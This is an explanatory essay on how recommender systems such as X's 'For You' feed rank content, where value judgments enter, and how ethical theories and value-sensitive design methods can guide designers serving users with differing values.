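# Building ethical values into recommender systems for users with different values

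## How recommenders choose what to show, and where values enter

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually without a search query. The items may be posts, news articles, songs, films, products, job openings or other people's accounts. Modern recommenders descend from the collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s, which suggested to each person items that people with similar tastes had liked. A large platform today runs many recommenders. One orders the main feed, while others choose the next video, sort the comments, select notifications and suggest whom to follow.

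A recommender may have billions of items to choose from and a phone screen that holds two or three, so it needs a rule for what to show first. Any such rule serves some people and purposes better than others. Engineers can choose those purposes or let them follow from whatever is easiest to measure. Choosing them means deciding which values the system should serve, finding a way to measure each one, and building the measures into the software. Engineers also have to do this for users who disagree, because one platform has to serve both people who want political argument and people who came for pictures of their grandchildren, and a feed that suits the first group will fail the second.

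### One post on its way to a feed

Suppose a teacher posts on X (formerly Twitter) that the council should not close the town library, and an hour later a reader across town opens the app. X is a useful example because it has published much of the code behind its default feed, "For You." The notes to its May release list, in order, the stages the feed uses to choose posts (X, 2026). In August the company also published the weights it gives different signals (Slashdot, *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, citing TechCrunch). *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide for platforms and policymakers, describes nearly the same stages for large platforms in general.

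The first stage collects candidate posts. Platforms usually remove posts that break their rules before this stage, and X also runs a visibility check near the end of the process. When the reader opens the app, X gathers a few thousand posts, mainly from two sources. One holds recent posts from accounts the reader follows. The other searches the whole network by turning the reader's history and every post into lists of numbers, then retrieving the posts whose numbers best match the reader's. The teacher's post can come from either source. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the reader has already seen, and posts that come from blocked authors or contain muted words. If the reader has muted "library", the filters remove the teacher's post.

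The ranking stage then scores the candidates and puts them in order. A neural network estimates how likely the reader is to like the teacher's post, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, or follow, mute, block or report her. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty such predictions. X multiplies each prediction by a weight, which is negative for reactions such as blocking, and adds up the results. The network scores each post independently of the other candidates.

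The last stage, which engineers call reranking, adjusts the list as a whole. According to the same walk-through, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the reader does not follow keep 75% of their score. If the reader does not follow the teacher and this is her second post in the pool, it keeps 0.625 × 0.75, or about 47%, of its ranking score. Another rule might move it back up, since X can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. A further pass spreads out similar posts. X then selects 50 posts and shows 35, using the extras to replace any that the visibility check removes.

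It is unclear how closely this matches the live feed. Commenters on Slashdot reasonably objected that nobody outside the company can verify that X runs the code it publishes. Wiedemann adds in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the code is less transparent than it looks, because a learned model now controls the selection. Readers of the code can see that a reply counts more than a like, but not which posts the model predicts people will reply to. The figures are still good evidence of the kind of decision built into a feed.

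### Engagement, and why platforms rank by it

In the ranking stage, recommenders mostly predict engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) defines engagement as behaviour that occurs during normal use of a platform and is thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Clicks, likes, comments and watch time count, but survey answers do not, because filling in surveys is not part of normal use. Under this definition, engagement is a chosen proxy for value, and it can mislead. For example, people comment on posts they admire and on posts that enrage them, and a count of comments does not distinguish between the two.

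Platforms have a good commercial reason to rank this way. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a daylong workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. Several of those platforms had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent less time there and were less likely to keep coming back. On platforms funded by advertising, more time means more advertisements seen and, as Moehring and colleagues point out, more data for targeting them. Behavioural data is also abundant, because a platform records what all its users click but can survey only a small fraction of them.

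Companies pursue engagement as a means to retention, the habit of returning. Cunningham (2023) argues in *Ranking by Engagement* that company leaders would trade a good deal of engagement for more daily users, and that teams receive engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long term.

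Engagement is a flawed measure because it records an immediate reaction. Cunningham compares relying on it to selling apples by their looks, which would leave shoppers with beautiful, bland apples. This matters a great deal for claims of fact, because a false headline can be as intriguing as a true one, but it hardly matters for jokes and photographs, which viewers can mostly judge at a glance. Many of the workshop's participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to score worse on measures of quality, and most platforms give such measures substantial weight to compensate. "Ranking by engagement" is therefore a simplification, and a full ranking formula often has hundreds of further terms.

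Companies can make engagement a goal at different levels, and the level also matters. Cunningham and colleagues separate four: the ranking formula, the one- or two-week experiments that decide whether a feature launches, the goals a team has to meet over six to twelve months, and the company-wide headline goals. If a company puts a quality score into its formula but still promotes people for raising clicks, the quality score probably won't last.

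### Why no ranking is neutral

People most readily see value judgments in moderation, since somebody has to decide what counts as abuse or fraud. The other stages also involve value judgments, but less obvious ones.

The candidate-collection step determines which posts can be ranked. Searching for posts that match the reader's history builds in the assumption that people should get more of what they have responded to before. X's code also applies stricter visibility rules to posts from authors the reader doesn't follow. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, following an author removes 26 checks. A spam filter strict enough to miss nothing will also catch innocent posts, so X has to judge which mistake is worse, and it accepts blocking innocent posts more readily when the reader doesn't follow the author.

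In ranking, the weights set how much each reaction counts. A heavy weight on replies favours both conversation and quarrels. Reranking divides attention among authors. The discount on repeated posts by the same author increases variety by reducing prolific writers' exposure, and the boost for small accounts prioritises a newcomer's chance of an audience over showing the reader the best predicted match. To serve advertisers, X can also reorder posts after ranking so that advertisements appear only beside content it considers safe for brands.

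Engineers often resist the idea that recommenders make value judgments. Cunningham reports a common argument inside companies that users reveal their preferences through engagement and that judging quality is paternalistic. But it is also a moral position to say that what people do in the moment is the right guide to what they should get, and many people who have stayed up late scrolling would disagree with it. Companies also have reasons to avoid appearing to judge content. By Cunningham's account, Facebook's News Feed engineers were told in 2020 to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to speak only of user preferences.

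A chronological feed, which shows the newest post first, ignores what a post says but favours whoever posts most. Several legislatures have treated it as a solution, and it has real merits: anyone can understand it, and a reader who dislikes the result can unfollow someone. But suppose a reader follows 50 accounts, of which 49 post once a day and one posts 40 times. That one account fills 40 of the day's 89 places, or 45% of the feed. People who notice this have a reason to post more often, which is why Moehring and colleagues say that chronological feeds reward spam-like behaviour. Platforms seem to know this, since the "chronological" feeds in their own experiments typically kept some quality filters and diversity rules. Chronological order also makes little sense for a film or music service, because few people want whatever arrived last.

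### Values, standards and specifications

If every ranking favours something, the designer needs to be clear about what kind of thing it favours. Stray and colleagues define values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". They take this definition from value-sensitive design, a method that brings the values of affected people into technical work from the start. Interviews or surveys can establish what people consider important, but not whether a value deserves weight in a given decision. A justified standard is one that good reasons support, and survey results may be relevant to those reasons but cannot supply them.

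In one of their examples, a recommender can infer that a person has an eating disorder, research indicates that dieting videos lead to bad outcomes for such people, and the person asks for dieting videos. The person plainly values control over their own feed. Whether the platform may, or even must, override the request is a question about standards that cannot be answered from the request alone.

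If the designers conclude that the platform should intervene, they must turn that conclusion into a value specification that software can follow. This states exactly which values the system should serve, how to measure each and how much each counts. For example, it might allow no more than two dieting videos in any 50 items for users whom a model gives a more than 80% probability of having an eating disorder. The designers must choose each of these numbers, and the rule raises a privacy problem that the original question barely mentioned, since the platform must now estimate the mental health of all its users. An exact specification can still serve a bad standard, or serve a good one badly, for instance by flagging athletes and missing the people it was meant to protect. Testing can expose errors like these, but it can't show that the standard itself is bad.

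### From a chosen value to a product

Stray and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, Google and Spotify, describe seven steps a company takes to build a value into a recommender. They rely heavily on their own experience because public documentation is thin. They present a tidied version of current practice and don't claim it is ideal. Their running example is a news service that hopes to help readers understand several political perspectives by recommending more diverse articles.

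1. The team studies possible side effects. It looks at how earlier attempts to build tolerance through exposure failed, tests the idea with users and checks whether some of them react against unfamiliar views.
2. It chooses a metric. Human raters might judge whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives, and their answers then train a model to make the same judgment automatically.
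3. It compares designs. The service could show related articles from other viewpoints beneath each story and leave the ranking alone, or it could change the ranking.
4. It implements the chosen design. Diversity belongs to a list and not to any single article, so a system that scores items one at a time, as X's does, has to handle it elsewhere or pay the higher cost of scoring whole lists.
5. It evaluates the result, first on stored data and then in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares them with everyone else. If diversity rises and engagement falls, people inside the company negotiate over whether the trade is worth it.
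6. It sets guardrails, which are limits on how far any later change may reduce the diversity score.
7. It monitors the system for faults and for shifts in what users do, and keeps asking whether the original goal is being met and still deserves to be.

The example assumes that readers currently see too little diversity and that seeing more would make them more tolerant. Its authors flag both assumptions, and the evidence on each is mixed. A team could carry out all seven steps competently and produce a more varied feed without making readers more tolerant.

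Stray and colleagues also assume that someone has already decided to prioritise the value. They offer no method for making that decision in a way that considers everyone affected, which they call "a major open problem". The same problem arises within the seven steps. Diversity in news can mean wider choice for the consumer, tolerance between opposing groups or a challenge to the status quo, and whoever writes the question for the raters in step two picks one of these meanings. Whoever settles the negotiation in step five decides how much engagement or safety a gain in diversity is worth. The company's own staff normally make both decisions, although a few organisations have experimented with involving outsiders in choosing the metric.

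## Choosing the ethical standards

Surveys alone can't justify a standard, so designers need to settle what makes a recommendation ethically better or worse before they ask people what they value. For example, it could be unfair for a job site to show women fewer adverts for senior posts than men, even if most of its users said they didn't mind.

Engineers often describe a recommender's task as finding good items. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020) point out in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* that this leaves open which items to choose from, what makes an item good and how to test whether it is. A shop may count a recommendation as good if the customer buys the item, while a hotel site that wants to help people decide has to consider what the traveller is trying to do. Both definitions depend on a judgement about what matters, which often nobody has argued for.

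### Six areas of concern

Milano and colleagues reviewed 37 works on the ethics of recommenders. They assume only that both actions and consequences matter morally, so they don't have to choose between moral theories. A recommender can therefore do wrong by lowering someone's utility (roughly, how well things go for them) or by violating their rights, either immediately or by exposing them to a risk. A platform that stores medical searches carelessly wrongs its users even if nobody steals the data, just as a doctor wrongs a patient by treating them negligently, even if the patient recovers.

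The review sorts the problems into six areas:

- Inappropriate content. One group of researchers proposed screening recommendations against a database of a region's accepted cultural norms. Such a filter might spare people offence, but a government could use a similar one to hide politically sensitive material.
- Privacy. A platform can profile someone who has shared very little by using data from people who resemble them. This may be welcome in medical research and unwelcome when the person applies for a job or a loan.
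- Autonomy and personal identity. YouTube's autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, and participants in one study described "just one more video" turning into a couple of hours. McCann, O’Brolchain and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Issues of Social Media Companies and the Attention Economy*, cite this case, and found that 40 of the 86 papers they reviewed dealt with autonomy, more than with any other group of issues.
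- Opacity. A shopper looks at dog collars and then sees an advert for dog food. The shop can say that she would not have seen it without the collars, but it may struggle to explain why it chose that brand for her.
- Fairness. According to research described in *Multistakeholder fairness in tourism*, travel recommenders tend to rank nearby, lower-quality venues above better ones further away, which costs deserving businesses exposure.
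- Polarisation and social manipulation. A small but very active group can push an item up everyone's rankings by interacting with it heavily, and political campaigns have an obvious reason to try.

Milano and colleagues class unfair treatment and encroachment on autonomy as immediate violations of rights, and privacy problems and polarisation mainly as risks to rights.

Their main finding was that most of the literature judged recommendations from the standpoint of the person receiving them, even when the topic was fairness or privacy. One of their examples is a shop that promotes slow-selling products to reduce unsold stock. Clearing stock may be a legitimate interest, but researchers who look only at the customer treat the promotion as a bias in an otherwise accurate system. Nobody can work out how much weight that interest deserves while it is coded as a correction factor. The customer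 may not even be the person who matters most, for example when someone is buying a birthday present for a friend.

User-centred remedies have a related weakness. If a platform responds to ethical complaints by adding settings, users have to protect themselves, and those who understand the settings end up better protected than those who don't. A person who blocks a topic also reveals to the platform that the topic may distress them.

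More researchers now recognise the neglect of other parties. *Responsible and robust evaluation for real-world recommendation and search systems* (Bellogín, Sánchez and Sebastiá, 2026) lists conflicting interests among stakeholders as something deployed systems must handle. To settle such conflicts, a designer needs some way of weighing one concern against another.

### Welfare, rights and autonomy in one case

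Suppose a video app infers from a man's searches and viewing that he probably has diabetes and doesn't know it. The app puts a health service's video about blood tests at the top of his feed. The video is accurate and useful, but he didn't ask for it. Suppose also that the app flags 1,000 people this way, that 200 of them have diabetes, and that 40 of those 200 see a doctor sooner because of the video.

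Designers who want to maximise welfare would add up the effects on everyone and choose the option with the best total. They would weigh 40 earlier diagnoses against the 800 people who may worry for nothing and the embarrassment of anyone whose colleague glances at the screen. On these numbers they would probably show the video, but a less accurate model or a more frightening video could reverse that decision.

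Rights, by contrast, limit what the platform may do even when breaking them would produce a better total. Designers who take this approach would first ask whether the app may infer an illness at all. Milano and colleagues note that people may not know what a system infers about them and might object if they did, and that an outsider who sees a recommendation may be able to deduce something sensitive about its recipient. The designers might ask for consent first, or show the video to every user over 45, which requires no inference about anyone's health. Rights can also require a platform to act. *A Right to Constructive Optimization*, which examines the European Union's rules for very large platforms, argues that these companies have a public duty to build recommenders with the interests of citizens and society in mind. That duty would hardly justify profiling everyone's health, but it might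 require a company to give reliable health information some prominence.

The third approach is to protect autonomy. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of the word. One is the capacity to act on motives we endorse and respond to good reasons. The other is the right to have others treat us as able to make our own informed decisions. The app could violate the right without impairing the capacity. For example, if it used an alarmist thumbnail to frighten people into clicking, an experienced user might ignore it, but the app would still have tried to steer him instead of treating him as able to decide for himself.

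An unrequested suggestion doesn't by itself threaten autonomy in either sense. Bonicalzi and colleagues think that recommenders, including those for health, may even strengthen the capacity by helping people notice reasons they would otherwise miss. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* also finds it implausible that recommendations inherently undermine autonomy, and attributes the danger to particular features, such as opaque, highly personalised steering. On this approach, what matters most is how the app makes the suggestion. It should say why the video appeared, avoid exploiting fear and make the suggestions easy to turn off. But a label such as "because you watched videos about thirst and tiredness" reduces the man's privacy even as it helps him judge the suggestion, since anyone holding his phone can read it.

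All three approaches favour an honest video that users have agreed to receive, but they differ on people who never agree. If one flagged person in ten opts in, and those who do are no more likely to benefit than the rest, about 4 of the 40 people would still be diagnosed earlier. Designers have to accept either that the other 36 will learn of their illness later because consent is required, or that the platform will profile the health of people who would have refused.

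Designers could reasonably start by ruling out options that violate rights, then choose among the rest by welfare, and use autonomy to decide how to deliver the suggestion. That order is itself a moral position, and someone who wanted only to maximise welfare would reject it because of those 36 people.

### Counting everyone's welfare

In *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi consider the parties that earlier work neglected. They identify four groups: users, providers such as hotels or musicians, the platform, and society. These groups' interests often conflict. A dating site may lose a customer by finding them the perfect match, and a route that suits every hiker may send too many people through a wildlife reserve.

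Milano and colleagues claim that the methods of multi-stakeholder recommendation are based on neoclassical welfare economics. This tradition assumes that people's choices reveal their preferences and that welfare means satisfying those preferences, so the analyst looks for the best balance of gains and losses. On this view, a recommender that directs attention and income among millions of people resembles what economists call a social planner, an imagined authority that allocates resources for everyone's benefit. Milano and colleagues adopt this framework because designers use it most and find it easiest to implement, but explicitly don't endorse it as the correct moral theory.

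They use Spotify to show what the framework can reveal. By their account, the company pooled subscription money and divided it according to each artist's share of all streams. Suppose two subscribers each pay £10 and the company takes no cut. One plays a pop star 90 times and the other plays a folk singer 10 times. The pop star gets £18 and the folk singer £2, so £8 of the folk fan's money goes to someone she never played. A designer who considers only listeners would miss this, because both subscribers heard what they wanted. The payment method also matters for the recommender, since every song it promotes moves money between artists.

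One objection to the framework is that nobody can list everyone a recommendation affects. Promoting a song, for example, may change the popularity of a genre and, through it, a whole fashion. Milano and colleagues reply that every ethical theory concerned with consequences has this problem, and that designers should draw an explicit boundary, justify it and leave it open to challenge. Another objection is that no common unit exists for comparing a listener's enjoyment with a musician's income. They answer that user-centred systems already involve hidden comparisons of this kind, as when the shop promotes slow-selling stock.

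A more serious problem is that satisfying people's preferences doesn't always improve their welfare. A person who keeps choosing sugary snacks over fruit may also care about their health, so satisfying the preference they display can leave them worse off. Economists sometimes try to work out what people would choose if they were well informed and consistent, but this requires knowledge of people's beliefs and reasoning that a recommender rarely has. When several people share an account, such as a family with one Netflix login, the preferences the system records may not match those of any one person.

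Recommenders also help form the preferences that designers use to judge them. If a feed gradually teaches someone to enjoy angry political videos and then supplies them, it satisfies a preference the person now really has. On a strict preference-satisfaction view, this counts as a success. Milano and colleagues respond that these problems affect user-centred recommenders just as much. Since large platforms can't do without recommenders, they argue, the practical course is to audit them, monitor the preferences they pick up and explain their suggestions.

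These replies work as a defence of counting more people, but they are a much weaker defence of welfare economics, because a problem that affects both approaches may be a reason to doubt what they have in common. Designers could count all four groups and still measure welfare by health, income or considered judgment instead of by choices. Adding groups to a formula also does not protect anyone's rights. If privacy is one term in a weighted sum, a large enough gain elsewhere will always outweigh the harm of violating it.

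### Can value-sensitive design tell right from wrong?

Value-sensitive design also takes account of everyone affected, but Manders-Huits argues in *Designing for Moral Identity in Information Technology* that it lacks an ethical theory. The argument appeared as a journal article in 2011, and *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* repeated it in March 2026.

Manders-Huits imagines an online system that uses a questionnaire to advise patients with aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels. The patients can't see how the system arrived at its advice or what other treatments exist. If many of them told researchers that they feared for their autonomy, some might have misunderstood the system, and others might mean different things by "autonomy". In a survey of web users that Manders-Huits discusses, 67% feared security problems and 49% feared privacy problems,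 but those figures don't show whether the respondents meant the same thing by security or whether security deserves priority.

Better research could fix much of this, but Manders-Huits's deeper objection would apply even to a perfect survey, because the fact that people hold a value doesn't show that they should. Philosophers often call ignoring this gap the naturalistic fallacy. The founders of value-sensitive design accept that facts don't entail values, but they also write that values depend on people's interests and desires within a culture. Manders-Huits considers this a sociological account of values, not an ethical one. In one of their projects, a simulation of land use and transport, stakeholders disagreed widely, and the team let each of them select the indicators that mattered to them. Manders-Huits admires the project but finds no way in the method to separate moral values from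 "mere preferences, wishes and whims".

The criticism is right, but surveys are still relevant because applying most moral theories requires facts about people. Designers have to know what benefits users to maximise their welfare, and what users want to respect their autonomy. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* treats whether society accepts a design and whether the design is morally acceptable as separate questions.

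Manders-Huits wants design teams to state their ethical theory, say whose values they will consider and include a "values advocate" who questions their choices. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, agree that teams should state a theory and suggest which kind. They consider a principle such as "maximise utility" too abstract to guide a design team. Reasoning from similar cases also requires principles, because the team needs one to decide which similarities matter. They favour mid-level principles, such as respect for autonomy, which bind unless an equal or stronger duty conflicts with them. The team then makes each principle specific by spelling out who must do what, to whom and when. For example, "respect privacy" might become "do not infer a diagnosis unless the user has agreed".

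Such principles are attractive because rival theories often agree on them. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant disagree about why autonomy matters, but both can accept a rule that protects it. Unfortunately, this agreement helps least in the hardest cases. The two might accept duties to protect privacy and health and still disagree about the 36 late diagnoses. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge that people specify and balance principles differently. They also let practitioners pick the theory, and *Ethics and Values in Design* observes that this leaves a lot to the designer. A company could pick whichever theory suits its product, but stating its choice would at least let outsiders challenge it.

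Cenci and Cawthorne (2020), in *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, rely on fair procedures instead. Their case study is a drone that carried medical supplies and blood samples between a Peruvian city and a remote village in the Amazon. They argue that it would be paternalistic for designers to start such a project with a fixed list of universal values. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, who judges people's well-being by what they are really able to do and be, Cenci and Cawthorne want values to emerge from public debate among as many interested people as possible. Unlike a survey, debate requires participants to give reasons and allows them to change their minds. Ekstrand et al. (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, argue similarly that recommenders will serve social good best when the people who live with the consequences have power over design and evaluation.

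A fair procedure gives people a reason to accept a result they dislike, which a designer's private ethical theory does not. But someone has to decide what makes the procedure fair, including who takes part and whether some results are ruled out. If a job site's users were mostly men, they could debate openly and courteously and still vote to show women fewer senior jobs. Procedures therefore need some standards that participants can't vote away.

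### What follows from moral disagreement

Disagreement about ethics doesn't show that ethics is a matter of opinion or that designers should stay out of it. People once disagreed about whether smoking causes cancer, even though there was a right answer. Designers can't stay out of it in any case, because declining to choose leaves the present ranking in place. Following the majority is also a choice, and often a bad one for minorities.

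Some apparent moral disagreements are about facts or the meanings of words. Two people may argue over the diabetes video because one doubts that it gets anyone to a doctor, which a trial could test. Or one may take "privacy" to mean that the company won't sell the data, while the other takes it to mean that a colleague won't see the screen. Even full agreement wouldn't remove every conflict. Manders-Huits distinguishes disputes between people from dilemmas in which values conflict, and even a single designer who cares about both health and privacy faces such a dilemma.

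Disagreement gives designers a reason to be less confident and to prefer choices they can undo. If a team believes that inferring illness is permissible but knows that many thoughtful people consider it a serious wrong, it would do well to start with users who opt in. The team can include more users later, but it can't undo the exposure of someone's illness. It also owes the people who lose out an explanation they can assess without sharing its moral theory.

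Letting each person choose will resolve only some disputes. Data from users who consent can help a platform draw conclusions about users who refused, and a hotel's income depends on the rankings that everyone sees. Designers have to settle such matters for everyone. Before they begin their research, they should write down which practices they would reject whatever the surveys show, and which decisions they are willing to leave to users. On the job site, they might refuse to let any vote reduce women's access to adverts for senior posts, but let users decide how many adverts they see in a day.

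## Finding out who is affected and what they value

Once a design team has listed what it would reject regardless of what people say, it can find out whom the recommender affects and what they care about. The best-known method is value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others have developed since the mid-1990s. It helps teams notice people and concerns they would otherwise miss, but as its philosophical critics point out, it can't determine which values deserve weight.

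### Three kinds of investigation

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide the work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Suppose a regional newspaper wants its app to rank stories differently for each reader.

The team can do much of the conceptual investigation before it speaks to anyone. It lists the direct stakeholders, who use the system, and the indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. Readers and editors are direct stakeholders in the newspaper's app. A man whose arrest the paper reported is an indirect stakeholder, and if the police drop the case, he has a strong interest in whether the app keeps recommending the story. Indirect stakeholders are easy to overlook. Researchers working on a phone app for bus passengers used this kind of analysis to identify bus drivers as important indirect stakeholders.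 *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) mentions that project and recommends listing as many indirect groups as possible. The team should then give priority to groups the system affects strongly, particularly on a moral issue, and to large groups it affects somewhat.

The team also has to say what it means by each value. If the newspaper wants "informed" readers, it might mean people who know the day's main events, or people who understand a local planning dispute well enough to vote on it. These goals would need different rankings. Team members should also keep their own values separate from the project's. The designers of the land-use and transport simulation that Manders-Huits admired favoured environmental protection, but the project was committed to treating other aims, such as economic development, even-handedly, so they scheduled regular design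 reviews to make sure it did.

In the empirical investigation, the team studies people, using any method from social science. An interviewer might ask whether the app may use a reader's location, and then ask why. The reasons matter because one reader may fear a violent former partner while another merely dislikes advertising, and only the second would be satisfied if the newspaper promised not to sell the data. Varying one detail at a time also helps. Researchers studying online public records asked people how comfortable they were with searches by state, city, neighbourhood and home address. The newspaper could ask the same questions to find out how precisely it can use location to choose local news before readers feel watched. In another study, parents considered a phone app for monitoring teenagers, first as if they used it themselves and then as if the parent of their teenager's friend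 used it. The newspaper could similarly ask people to judge a crime story first as a reader and then as the suspect's sister.

The technical investigation examines the software. The newspaper's engineers might find that their ranking model learns only from clicks, which don't show whether anyone understood the planning dispute. They can also design new features to support a value, such as a rule that stops the app from recommending an arrest story once the police drop the case.

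Teams are supposed to move back and forth between these investigations. Friedman and colleagues illustrate this with a project on cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer. The researchers first decided that informed consent online requires disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then checked two web browsers against these criteria and found that in 1999, as in 1995, both accepted all cookies by default. After building and testing a better browser, they added "minimal distraction" to the criteria, because people who face constant requests for consent may stop reading them. Users of a news app that explained every ranking decision might stop reading the explanations for the same reason.

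### Value dams and flows

This kind of research usually produces more wishes than a team can satisfy, and some of them conflict. Miller and colleagues addressed this in 2007 with a method called value dams and flows. A value dam is an option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose, and the team removes it. A value flow is an option that many stakeholders find appealing, and the team prioritizes it unless it is also a dam. Objections count for much more than support, which makes sense if a strong objection often signals serious harm, while missing out on an appealing feature usually just disappoints people.

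Miller and colleagues worked with a large software company on a shared store of knowledge and code. According to Friedman and colleagues' survey of methods, the project had to balance reputation, privacy and people's awareness of each other's work. The team considered both technical features, such as anonymous posts, and management policies, such as whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews. An engineer worried about looking ignorant might need protection from both before asking a question.

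Suppose the newspaper asks 200 readers about five features and gets these invented results:

| Proposed feature | Strongly object | Find it appealing |
|---|---|---|
| More stories from the reader's own town | 4 (2%) | 142 (71%) |
| A note saying why each story appears | 2 (1%) | 76 (38%) |
| A limit on crime stories | 10 (5%) | 110 (55%) |
| An opposing view beneath each political story | 16 (8%) | 128 (64%) |
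| Ranking by where the reader goes during the day | 46 (23%) | 114 (57%) |

If the team removes anything that at least 7% of readers strongly oppose and prioritises anything that at least 60% like, it will drop the opposing views and the location tracking, and prioritise only the local stories. With thresholds of 10% and 50%, it will drop only the tracking, and prioritise the local stories, the opposing views and the limit on crime stories. Changing the thresholds would make the app quite different even if readers' opinions stayed the same.

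Friedman and colleagues report that researchers have used a threshold of around 7–10% for dams, but they call the right figure an open question. A survey of 200 people can't reliably distinguish 7% from 10%. If 8% of a random sample that size object, the share among all readers could plausibly be from 5% to 13%.

The result also depends on how the team groups people. Suppose the ten people who oppose the limit on crime stories are among 20 respondents from a neighbourhood with many burglaries. Half of the neighbourhood's respondents object, but they make up only 5% of the full survey. Counting each group separately would reveal this, but it would also give small groups a lot of power. If the newspaper has 12 reporters, a single objector is 8% of that group and could block a feature at the lower threshold.

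The method has two further weaknesses. It counts objections without assessing the reasons for them, so a few bigots could block coverage of a minority unless the team has already ruled that out. It also favours the current ranking if the team tests only proposed changes. Perhaps 15% of readers strongly object to the current ranking, so the team should ask about that too.

### A ready-made list of values

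Interviewees may not mention everything that matters to them, so a list of values to check against is useful. Stray and colleagues began theirs by combining four earlier sources: a survey of AI ethics policy documents, a large BBC user research project, a collection of well-being measures relevant to AI, and an ethical design process from the engineering association IEEE. They then invited members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit network of roughly 100 organisations, to a workshop, and about 40 people came. Of the 29 who stated their background in a survey beforehand, 14 came from civil society, eight from industry and seven from universities. The organisers added values from the workshop transcripts, a follow-up survey and readings that participants suggested, then merged and edited the entries over several rounds.

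The final list has about thirty values under six themes. Usefulness includes users' control over the recommender and their agency in the rest of their lives, such as in finding work. Well-being ranges from mental health and belonging to entertainment and awe. Legal and human rights include privacy, fairness and freedom of expression. Public discourse covers accuracy, diversity, knowledge, civic engagement and tolerance. The fifth theme is safety, and the sixth, societal values, includes labour, tradition, duty and environmental sustainability.

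A single entry in a list of values can still cover several concerns. Privacy, for instance, can refer to what the system infers about someone, what it directly reveals to others, or what others can work out from its recommendations. A platform could stop directly revealing users' information to others and still infer just as much about them. The values also conflict. Letting people say anything they like protects free expression but may make others feel threatened.

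Almost all the workshop's participants were based in the United States. The organisers had expected this, and added ideas from a global list of virtues, from the feminist ethic of care and from African philosophical traditions that emphasise relationships. This was sensible, but reading about a tradition is no substitute for asking people who live by it how they would resolve a conflict such as one between duty and self-expression. The narrow sample probably matters most for societal values such as duty and tradition, which a workshop in Lagos or Jakarta might have discussed at length. Stray and colleagues report that societal values did not come up as particularly relevant to online platforms in the workshop or the literature they reviewed, and that the importance of these values varies considerably between cultures.

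The participants were also experts from organisations with an interest in AI, although the BBC study included the views of ordinary users. The list is therefore useful for deciding what to ask users, but it is a poor guide to how much people care about each value. Stray and colleagues say they weren't trying to find universal values.

### Where the people who build a system differ from those who use it

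In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) compared what the two groups meant by the same values. They studied a Chinese commerce platform that recommends restaurants, shops and other local services. After a literature review and two focus groups, they interviewed 20 users and ten practitioners: six algorithm engineers, two product managers and two software architects. They settled on five values: recommendation quality, privacy, transparency, fairness and trustworthiness. Both groups cared about all five, but they often meant different things by them.

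Practitioners judged quality by metrics such as click and purchase rates, averaged over all users. Users thought about how long it took to find something good, or how bad the worst suggestion was. One woman said that seeing a particular food could make her feel sick and stop her eating at all, but an average click rate would count that suggestion the same as any other item she didn't click. Users also wanted more variety and novelty than practitioners prioritised. Practitioners had tried to provide variety with rules such as requiring at least three categories among the top ten items, but some users found the resulting lists messy.

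On privacy, practitioners emphasised that they used data only with permission and removed identifying details first. Some users worried about things these steps don't address, such as companies sharing data with each other or an algorithm guessing their income. Others had no concerns, and one was happy to share more data for better suggestions. Practitioners tried to make the system transparent by attaching short explanations such as "delicious and hygienic" to items. Many users hadn't noticed these or found them uninformative. They mainly wanted to know what data the system used and why it made mistakes.

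Practitioners and users differed most clearly over fairness. Practitioners worried that popular shops would take nearly all the exposure and drive the others off the platform, so they gave lesser-known shops extra chances. Users worried about paying more than other customers and about shops paying for higher positions in the list. As a result, recommending lesser-known shops to be fair could look unfair to users. One user said that whenever the platform recommended a new shop, he suspected the shop had paid a lot for the recommendation.

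Practitioners tried to earn trust by checking merchants and filtering out fake reviews. Users knew that some shopkeepers offered a free drink or kebab in return for praise, and they judged the system by its worst failures. Chen and colleagues conclude that practitioners pay too much attention to average performance.

The interviews are good evidence that these differences exist, but they can't show how common the differences are. All 20 users were between 20 and 40 years old, and 12 of them were students or worked in technical jobs. Chen and colleagues interviewed no merchants, even though the rankings affect merchants' incomes, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

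They also dropped control and autonomy from their list because interviewees said little about them, although autonomy is the most discussed issue in the literature on the ethics of social media. The interviewees may not have cared, since a bad lunch recommendation does little harm, and several gave a similar reason for not minding the lack of transparency. But people rarely mention influence they haven't noticed. Designers shouldn't take silence in an interview as permission, especially if they plan to apply the results to a system that recommends news or medical advice.

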